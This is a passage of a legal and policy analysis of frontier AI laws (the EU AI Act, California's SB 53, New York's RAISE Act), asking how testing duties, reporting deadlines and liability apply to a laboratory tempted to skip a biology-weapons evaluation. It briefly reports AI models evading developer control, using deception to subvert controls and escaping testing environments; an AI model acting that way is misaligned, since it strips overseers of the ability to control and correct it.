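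Whether these fines deter a laboratory depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose the laboratory had a turnover of €10 billion last year, so that the maximum fine is €300 million, and that skipping the biology trial saves it €40 million in delay and legal risk. Skipping the trial then saves money unless the chance of paying the maximum fine is above about 13%. If the laboratory has signed the Code, its Model Report must cover biology, and the AI Office would be unlikely to miss a blank section. But if a perfunctory evaluation carries only a 2% chance of the same fine, the expected fine is €6 million, much less than the laboratory saves by avoiding a proper trial.

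Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover doubles every year, a fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover is 1.5% of the current year's. However, the Commission can order a provider to recall a model, which could cost much more than any fine.

Article 101 provides no penalty for individual executives. If a chief executive skips the evaluation, her company may be fined, but she does not face prison under the Act.

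## What must frontier developers publish and report under US state laws?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, follow those rules, and summarise the resulting assessments when they release a model. Neither law sets a minimum test, so a developer's own published rules largely determine what it must find out about its model. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027.

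### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also limits civil penalties to these large developers. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue must still publish some basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

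The computing total includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, so it is unclear who counts as a frontier developer when one company fine-tunes another's model. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service and the law counts both companies' computing, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer. But if the law counts only the computing Airbnb adds, a company could fine-tune and release someone else's powerful model without taking on a frontier developer's duties. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

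Both state laws deal only with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
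- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition appears to exclude a model that only helps a human hacker, as well as the large-scale manipulation that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must examine. It covers the biological weapons risk that the laboratory suspects, but the laws exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The laboratory could therefore argue that its model only repeats what textbooks contain, a claim that would be hard to disprove without a trial of the model.

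### The framework

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
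4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
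9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

SB 53 requires companies to describe each subject but sets no standard for any of them. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it could perhaps comply by writing that it uses them when it thinks they would be useful.

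The company must also comply with its framework, which turns a voluntary policy into a legal obligation. If the laboratory's framework promises a trial with volunteers before every major release, skipping the trial violates SB 53. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone knew or suspected that the model was dangerous.

The company can change its promises, however. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose the chief executive deletes a required test she doesn't want a week before release. The public might not learn of the change until three weeks after the release. A court might hold the company to the old version until the new one is published, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

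### What the public and the state receive

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put this information in a system card, a technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

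The summaries only have to cover assessments done under the framework. The laboratory's two worried biologists weren't doing such an assessment, so the report doesn't have to mention them, but SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of risks from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the state might want this information. But a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year.

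### Redaction and retention

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53's only record-keeping rule requires a developer to keep whatever it redacts for five years. Suppose the laboratory runs the biology trial and writes in its transparency report that the model gave volunteers substantial help with two stages of making a weapon, but redacts which two. It must keep the names of those stages. The volunteers' plans, the virologists' scores and the internal emails about them were never in the report, so the laboratory could delete them once it had written the summary, unless another law required it to keep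 them.

### New York's two versions

New York has enacted two quite different laws called the RAISE Act. The first, which the legislature passed in 2025, became law that December. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March that Governor Kathy Hochul had since signed an amendment. It became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. The state code's current publication rules, set out in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), are the same as those in the bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in January.

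New York's amended act covers the same large developers as SB 53 and requires a framework on the same ten subjects, with the same rules on transparency reports, redaction and five-year retention. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. "Handles" suggests an account of what the company's staff do, whereas a statement of its general philosophy could meet the Californian wording. It is unclear how much weight courts will give this difference. A company that operates nationwide will probably publish one framework for both states, in which case Californians will benefit from New York's wording too.

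The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), created an office within the Department of Financial Services to run New York's act. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule. Large developers in New York must also file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

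The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or information after an incident. It could probably use these powers to demand fuller descriptions of the tests developers run. It would have more trouble making them run a particular test, because the act doesn't require them to test.

### What the amendment removed

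The 2025 version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), came much closer to a testing duty. Before releasing a model, a large developer had to implement a written safety protocol. The protocol had to describe in detail a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer could choose the procedure. The developer had to show the attorney general the protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

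The developer then had to record the specific tests and their results, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the testing. It had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. That would have made it much harder for the laboratory to run its trial by phone and in meetings without minutes. The amended act has no equivalent requirement.

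The amendment also removed a ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied whether or not the developer knew of the risk, so the laboratory would have broken the law by releasing an unreasonably dangerous model even if it had skipped the trial. This gave it a reason to test before release. Under the amended act, the laboratory is in breach only if it fails to do what the act or its own framework requires.

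| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Published document | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | Safety protocol, including a detailed testing procedure | How the company "handles" the same ten subjects, "in detail" |
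| Records to keep | Redacted information, for five years | Tests and results in repeatable detail, for the model's time in use plus five years | Redacted information, for five years |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

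California's law has a similar history. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omitted several of that bill's provisions, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and penalties that rose with the cost of computing. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030 and covered developers with revenue above $100 million. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025), legislators dropped the audits and raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns.

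### How little can a developer promise?

Under SB 53, a laboratory whose framework promises only to assess biological risk with written questions can comply by putting forty multiple-choice questions to the model in an afternoon and publishing a summary of the score. A rival whose framework promises a trial with volunteers must run that trial every time or break the law. Specific promises are easier to break, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague ones.

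A company probably has to promise something. Both laws define a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and their definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons. An attorney general could argue that a document without any method for assessing that danger isn't a framework. New York's attorney general could also object to a vague method, because the state's act requires detail. But if a company describes a weak test in detail, neither law gives an attorney general clear grounds to object that the test is weak.

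The penalties for breaking a promise are also small. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which is about 0.01% of turnover for a laboratory the size of the one in the EU example. The AI Act's cap is 3%. If skipping the biology trial again saves the laboratory $40 million, it would take 40 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel out the saving in California, compared with 14 under the amended RAISE Act and two under its 2025 version. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more than these fines, particularly if its customers are banks or governments.

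SB 53's preamble acknowledges that transparency has limits. The legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### The case for flexibility

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to avoid both risks by collecting evidence for later laws. Because companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped to write the 2025 California report that first set out this approach, so *Trust but Verify* is partly the designers' defence of their own work.

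The worry about entrenching bad rules is reasonable. If a statute had prescribed one of the 2025 cyber benchmarks, it might now require every developer to run a test that is too easy for its models. A legislature could also easily write an AI rule as narrow as the American rule for bicycle brakes.

A law can require a test without prescribing the method, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act does. California could have required large developers to test for biological danger by any method that competent outsiders would accept, and left the rest of SB 53 unchanged. The need for flexibility is therefore a good argument against a statutory list of tests, but a weaker one against requiring any testing.

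Collecting evidence also depends on developers looking for it. A company that avoids testing for a danger contributes no evidence about it, and legislators may take the company's silence as a sign that the danger is small. SB 53 also does little to help anyone check what developers report. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the tests behind a summary, and legislators removed the audits that might have exposed a poor one. Ziosi accepts that further measures should follow SB 53 and that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The report also treats the level of detail in frameworks as something the state still has to decide as it implements the law.

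### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for stronger state control of AI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, rather than letting them choose their own, and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. A state agency prepared the recommendations with four outside experts after what the governor's office described as dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

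If the legislature adopted the proposals on standards and testing, the laboratory could no longer avoid the biology trial by leaving it out of its framework, as long as the standards covered biology and required more than a list of questions. Testing during development would also close the gap that the EU's Code of Practice leaves before a model goes on the market.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license auditors and could withdraw the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, because an auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.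 Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

None of this was law at the start of December. Newsom wants the legislature to pass his administration's draft bill within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January if they don't act in time (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

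### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them or barring states from regulating a subject. It had not done so for frontier AI by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was no comprehensive federal legislation. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is still due to begin on 1 January.

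The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states through executive and agency action. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same executive order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal regulation already pre-empts conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to set state laws aside.

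The administration can still put political pressure on states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law much like SB 53 that would have required published safety plans and incident reports. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

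A federal statute would be a more serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill in the House of Representatives to pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Whether the existing duties survive might depend on how courts read "new", but California's proposal for compulsory independent testing would clearly be at risk.

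Trahan has since become more supportive of state laws. In a summary of the bill on 19 November, she called for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Judges or officials would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which may be hard when one law requires a detailed framework and another requires a particular test.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that states may move faster than Congress because Democrats also took full control of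 six more state governments.

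## How does a testing duty turn ignorance into legal knowledge?

When the law requires a test, a developer that skips it loses some of the protection that ignorance would otherwise give it in court. This can happen in five ways:

1. The law punishes the missing test itself, so nobody has to prove what the developer knew.
2. A statute treats the developer as knowing whatever reasonable care would have revealed.
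3. A victim who sues for damages uses the breach of the duty to show negligence.
4. A prosecutor uses the skipped test as evidence of wilful blindness.
5. The developer obeys and runs the test, and the record proves what it actually knew.

Normally, only wilful blindness or an actual record can support a conviction for a crime that requires knowledge. The others lead to fines, damages or convictions for lesser offences.

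### Punishing the missing test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act takes this approach, and American law has long applied it to household goods. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 makes it unlawful to fail to keep required records, make required reports or supply a required safety certificate. A toy maker that has no certificate because it never had the toy tested breaks the law even if the toy is harmless.

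California recently replaced duties that depended on knowledge with duties of this kind. Its earlier law on companion chatbots, AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user, required operators to take certain steps for users they knew were minors, such as disclosing that they were talking to an AI, so an operator that avoided finding out its users' ages had fewer duties. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, deletes those provisions, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The National Law Review explains that operators must instead determine each user's age by specified methods or give every user the protections meant for children.

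The new law puts an operator at a disadvantage if it doesn't know whether a user is a child. The protections include a default limit of two hours' use a day, and an operator that treats everyone as a child can't lift that limit for a user unless it has actual knowledge that the user is *not* a child.

SB 1119 also has a testing duty, which requires operators to carry out and document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot that children can use. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm the law covers. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court found that a negligently skipped assessment had affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million. Children and parents can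 sue over breaches of some other duties, such as maintaining a protocol for suicidal users, but not over a missing risk assessment.

Most of these requirements start on 1 July 2027, and one still depends partly on what the operator knows. An operator must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of them. An operator that never learns why a child stopped logging in may have no duty to keep the conversations that would explain the child's absence.

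### Knowledge that the law presumes

The Consumer Product Safety Act imposes civil penalties on anyone who "knowingly" violates it. The definition of "knowingly" in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* covers both actual knowledge and knowledge "deemed to be possessed by a reasonable man who acts in the circumstances", including whatever a company would have learned by taking due care to check what people told it. If an importer of electric heaters receives three letters about fires and files them unread, the law can treat the importer as knowing what an investigation would have shown. The statutory maximum is $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations, before adjustment for inflation.

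In its regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), which enforces the Act, applies the same idea to the duty to report a dangerous product. A company must report immediately once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a seriously hazardous defect. The agency considers the company to have that information as soon as it reaches an employee who can be expected to understand its significance. The agency then presumes that the company knows what a reasonably quick investigation would have revealed.

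If rules like these applied to AI models, the laboratory in the biology example would legally have the information before its chief executive heard anything, because its two staff biologists understand what their suspicion means. The agency could also treat the laboratory as knowing what a prompt inquiry would have found.

The regulations make reporting a little less risky for a company by letting it submit the information while expressly denying that it shows a defect. Under them, companies also should not wait for certainty or an injury before reporting.

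These rules mostly concern information that a company already has or should have obtained, such as complaints, lawsuits and laboratory reports. They don't directly require tests of a product that nobody has questioned. A testing duty would fill this gap, because a reasonable company would run a test the law requires and know the result. A court could then presume that a developer knew the result of a test it never ran. Someone would still have to establish what that result would have been, perhaps by running the test after an attack if the developer had kept the model.

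### When the duty to report begins

SB 53 and the RAISE Act presume much less. Their reporting deadlines start at different moments, and the wording that defines those moments matters a good deal to a developer that would rather not know.

| Rule | What starts the duty to report | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous, including what a reasonable investigation would have revealed | Immediately |
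| SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that it has | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Suppose an attack with a home-made pathogen kills 60 people. On Monday an AI laboratory receives transcripts from the police in which its model coached the attacker through the work. Three weeks later, the laboratory's inquiry confirms that the transcripts are genuine and that the help mattered. Under the RAISE Act, as worded in the New York State Senate bill, the transcripts probably support a reasonable belief as soon as they arrive, so the report is due that Thursday. Under SB 53, the laboratory could argue that it discovered the incident only when the inquiry ended,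 and so has another 15 days to report. The text doesn't rule out that argument, though a court might well reject it.

Under New York's wording, a company can't refuse to draw an obvious conclusion, but it can still avoid the facts, because the deadline depends on "learning" them. If the police don't call and the company never looks at how people use its model, it has learned nothing and neither state's deadline begins. The Consumer Product Safety Act is stricter because it presumes that the company knows both the facts and the conclusion.

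The state laws also start later in another sense, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A disastrous result in the biology trial fits none of these categories. An importer must report a dehumidifier that could catch fire before it harms anyone, but a developer has no duty to report a dangerous test result as an incident. The developer may have to disclose the result in its transparency report, but nowhere else.

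One provision of SB 53 could bring unwelcome facts to the chief executive's attention. According to the act's text on AGORA, a large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk anonymously raise concerns about a specific and substantial danger, and must share these disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If the biologists used this channel, there would be a record of their warning. But the quarterly update might come too late for a release six weeks away, and the company need not share a disclosure with an officer accused of wrongdoing in it. New York's act has no such channel.

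### Claiming that an untested model is safe

Both state laws forbid a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. They exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so good faith alone does not protect the developer.

The ban isn't limited to the documents that the laws require, so it could also apply to interviews and advertisements. If the chief executive tells a newspaper that her model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, she may honestly believe it, but if the claim is false, she will struggle to show that her belief was reasonable when two of her own biologists had warned her and she had declined to check. A rival that ran a careful trial and got a misleadingly reassuring result could make the same false claim and have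 a good defence.

The Consumer Product Safety Act makes it unlawful for a company to issue a false safety certificate if the company would have had reason to know it was false had it taken due care.

A cautious developer can avoid most of this risk by making no claims about biology. It could also write that it is "not aware of evidence" that the model helps with weapons, which is literally true if it never looked. A state attorney general could argue that this misleads readers, who will assume the company looked. An outright claim that the model does not help could be harder to prove false, since the state may first have to run the trial that the developer skipped, and even a successful case would cost a large developer little.

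### Suing for negligence

Courts often treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself. The classic American authority is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), in which a car struck and killed a man who was driving a buggy at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence, and that jurors weren't free to treat it as acceptable. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code has a similar effect. If someone breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect, the court presumes negligence. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person who wanted to obey the law might have.

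Families bereaved by the attack could try to use these rules if the laboratory had promised a biology trial in its framework and then skipped it. The laboratory would reply that only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and that the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue. But both laws preserve remedies under other law, so the families could sue for ordinary negligence and cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. It is uncertain whether a court would go further and presume negligence, because the legislature required compliance with the framework but the laboratory wrote the promise.

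Proving that the missing test caused the deaths would be harder. The families would have to show that a proper test would probably have revealed the danger, that a careful company would then have held back the model or added safeguards, and that this would have stopped the attacker. The laboratory's failure to test makes each step more speculative. The RAISE Act also confirms that a large developer can argue that someone else was responsible, and here an obvious person to blame is the attacker.

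A duty to run a specific test would help the families most. If a statute required a biology trial before release, they could more easily argue that the legislature had meant to protect people like their relatives from this danger. If the law lets the company choose the test, the families may have to argue over whether the company breached any duty.

### Proving wilful blindness

To show wilful blindness, a prosecutor must prove both belief and deliberate avoidance, and a testing duty helps mostly with proving the avoidance. When a test is optional, failing to run it may look like mere inaction, and the company can say it had other priorities. When the law requires the test, someone at the company probably has to decide to skip it. That decision may leave evidence, such as a lawyer's reminder, a compliance calendar entry or an email asking whether to cancel the test. Cost also becomes a much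 less convincing excuse for not testing.

None of this proves what the chief executive believed about the model. She may have skipped the trial because she was disorganised, or because she thought the requirement was silly and the model harmless. The prosecutor would still need testimony from the biologists that they told her a bad result was likely, or a message in which she said she expected one.

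A perfunctory test gives a defendant a better defence than no test. She can produce a score from, say, forty multiple-choice questions to show that she looked for problems. A jury could still find that she chose a weak test to avoid learning the truth, but it would need evidence of her reasons. A legal minimum standard for the test would help provide that evidence, because her staff would have to explain any departure from it.

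### Records that prove actual knowledge

If the company runs the test, its records can show directly what it knew. Such records can be important, as the prosecution of Charley Loh and Simon Chu shows. They ran a California company that imported Gree dehumidifiers from China. In July 2012 they received a customer's video of a burning dehumidifier, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced In First-Ever Criminal Prosecution For Failure To Report*, which summarises the indictment. In August, Chu had the plastic tested for flammability, and it burned. The company kept selling the machines until April 2013. It told the safety agency nothing until March of that year, and even then did not at first report the defects.

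Recalls of about 2.2 million dehumidifiers began that September, and the machines have since been linked to at least 450 reported fires. In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report the defects and conspiring to defraud the agency, and in June 2025 they received sentences of 38 and 40 months. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* cites their knowledge of the fires, the tests and their duty to report. Both have appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

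Even if Chu had never burned the plastic, the men would still have had the video and repeated reports of fires. The duty to report would have arisen anyway, and under the Act's broad definition of "knowingly" the company would still have risked a civil penalty. In 2016 the Gree companies agreed to pay a $15.45 million penalty. Skipping the test would have removed a damaging piece of evidence, but this could have helped Loh and Chu mainly in the criminal case, where the government had to prove that they broke the law knowingly and wilfully.

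Even with this evidence, the jury acquitted both men of wire fraud, MyNewsLA reported. The Act dates from 1972, but Arnold & Porter (2025) describe their prison sentences as the first for executives under its reporting duty. Prosecutors have since enforced the same duty against another company, Royal Sovereign International, which pleaded guilty and received an $8 million criminal fine over dangerous air conditioners (Peters & Peters, *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report*, 2026).

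The reporting law had not required Chu's test, but American water-pollution law makes companies routinely produce evidence that can be used against them. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory with a permit to discharge waste into a river must sample its discharges and send the results to the authorities. In *Sierra Club v. Union Oil* (1987), an environmental group sued an oil refinery over discharges that the refinery's own reports showed were above its permit limits. The company argued that some of the readings came from sampling errors. The federal appeals court held that a company may not contradict its own reports in this way, partly because the argument would reward careless sampling. In *Public Interest Research Group v. Yates Industries* (1991), another federal court was willing to hear evidence of laboratory error, but it required direct proof rather than speculation.

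The results of compelled safety tests on AI models could serve as admissions too, because the hearsay rule in American courts doesn't normally stop an opponent from using a company's own statements against it. But a pollution report can prove a violation almost by itself, since the permit sets a numerical limit and a company that exceeds it is liable regardless of what it knew. No law limits how much a model may help a novice with a pathogen. A bad test result would prove that the developer knew of the danger, but a court would still have to decide whether releasing the model was unlawful. The closest equivalents to a permit limit are the risk thresholds that developers set for themselves.

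### The biology trial under each law

The next table applies these rules to the laboratory. In every row, the model can in fact help a novice build a weapon. The last row uses a hypothetical crime, knowingly releasing a model with a dangerous capability, that none of the laws discussed here creates.

| Rule | The laboratory skips the trial and makes no claims | It skips the trial and claims the model is safe | It runs the trial, gets a bad result and releases the model |
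|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breach only if its framework promises the trial | Breach, unless the claim was made in good faith and was reasonable | No breach if it follows its framework and summarises the result honestly |
| RAISE Act | The same, but the framework must describe its testing in detail | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |
| Article 55 | Breach, unless another adequate evaluation covered the risk | The same, with a further possible fine if it misleads the AI Office | Breach if it fails to mitigate the risk |
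| Crime of knowing release | Guilty only if the jury finds wilful blindness | The same, though the claim may help to show that she was hiding something | Strong case, because the result proves knowledge of the danger |

Of the three existing laws, only Article 55 is likely to penalise a laboratory that skips the trial and says nothing. The imagined crime would instead give the chief executive an incentive to skip it. If a legislature created that crime and left SB 53 as it is, she would have a strong reason to keep the biology trial out of the company's framework.

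### Where presumed knowledge stops

Presumed knowledge is usually enough to make a company liable for a civil penalty or damages, but not to convict it of a crime that requires knowledge. The Consumer Product Safety Act applies its broad definition of "knowingly" only to civil penalties. Its criminal section requires a "knowing and willful" violation, for which a director or officer can go to prison for up to five years. Similarly, a federal statute on natural gas emergencies, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows civil penalties based on constructive knowledge but criminal penalties only for knowing and willful violations.

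Courts are unlikely to let a prosecutor prove knowledge merely by showing that a competent company would have run the test, partly for reasons of fairness. Someone who should have known of a danger was careless, and most people think carelessness deserves less punishment than going ahead with full knowledge. The missing test can still be evidence of what the defendant actually believed, but the jury has to infer that belief from it.

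Legislatures can create crimes that require only negligence. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to pollute a river negligently, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor who was at home when a worker on his project struck an oil pipeline with a backhoe. The court held that ordinary carelessness was enough, and the supervisor received six months in prison. An equivalent AI offence would make it a crime to release a dangerous model without the care a reasonable developer would take, and skipping a required test would be obvious evidence of carelessness.

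### Punishing the officer who could have prevented it

The responsible corporate officer doctrine goes further and lets courts convict an executive without proof of knowledge or ordinary negligence. In the leading case, *United States v. Park* (1975), John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He consulted the company's lawyer, who told him that the local vice-president was dealing with the problem. The inspectors returned a few months later and found rodents still contaminating food.

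The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction under federal food law. The government had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he knew about the contaminated food. The Court held that the law requires officers with such authority to seek out violations as well as remedy them, so remaining ignorant gives them little protection. Park had received warnings, which the Court considered relevant to whether he could reasonably rely on his subordinates, but the offence did not depend on them.

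Applied to AI, the doctrine could make it an offence for a responsible officer to allow a model's release without a required evaluation. The chief executive had the authority to order the biology trial and didn't use it. Her liability would not depend on whether she expected a bad result or had spoken to the biologists. The doctrine accepts powerlessness as a defence. She might raise it if no qualified virologists were available, but she would have to explain why she didn't delay the release.

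The main objection is that imprisoning people for something they didn't know about is unjust, and courts have accepted the doctrine largely because the penalties are light. Park's fine was $250. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. One judge dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison without proof of at least negligence. A sentence of several years without proof of knowledge would face a much stronger challenge, so a legislature that wants long sentences for AI executives will probably still have to require that proof.

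## Can lawyers keep compelled safety assessments secret?

Lawyers can usually keep their own advice about a safety assessment secret, but not a report that the developer must file or the raw results of its tests. American courts disagree about documents like the full assessment behind a published summary. This matters because a record of what a developer knew is of little use to a prosecutor or a bereaved family who can't get it.

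Suppose the laboratory has promised a biology trial in its frontier AI framework, so the chief executive can no longer cancel it without breaking the law. Her general counsel suggests that an outside law firm hire the virologists, receive their report and discuss it with her in person. The company would publish the short summary that SB 53 requires and refuse to hand over the rest, claiming that it is confidential legal advice.

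### What legal privilege covers

American law has two main protections of this kind. The first, attorney-client privilege, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The leading case on how it applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed employees, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court held that the privilege can cover what employees at any level tell a company's lawyers. The laboratory's two worried biologists could therefore have a privileged conversation with the general counsel, but the privilege would belong to the company, so they couldn't waive it.

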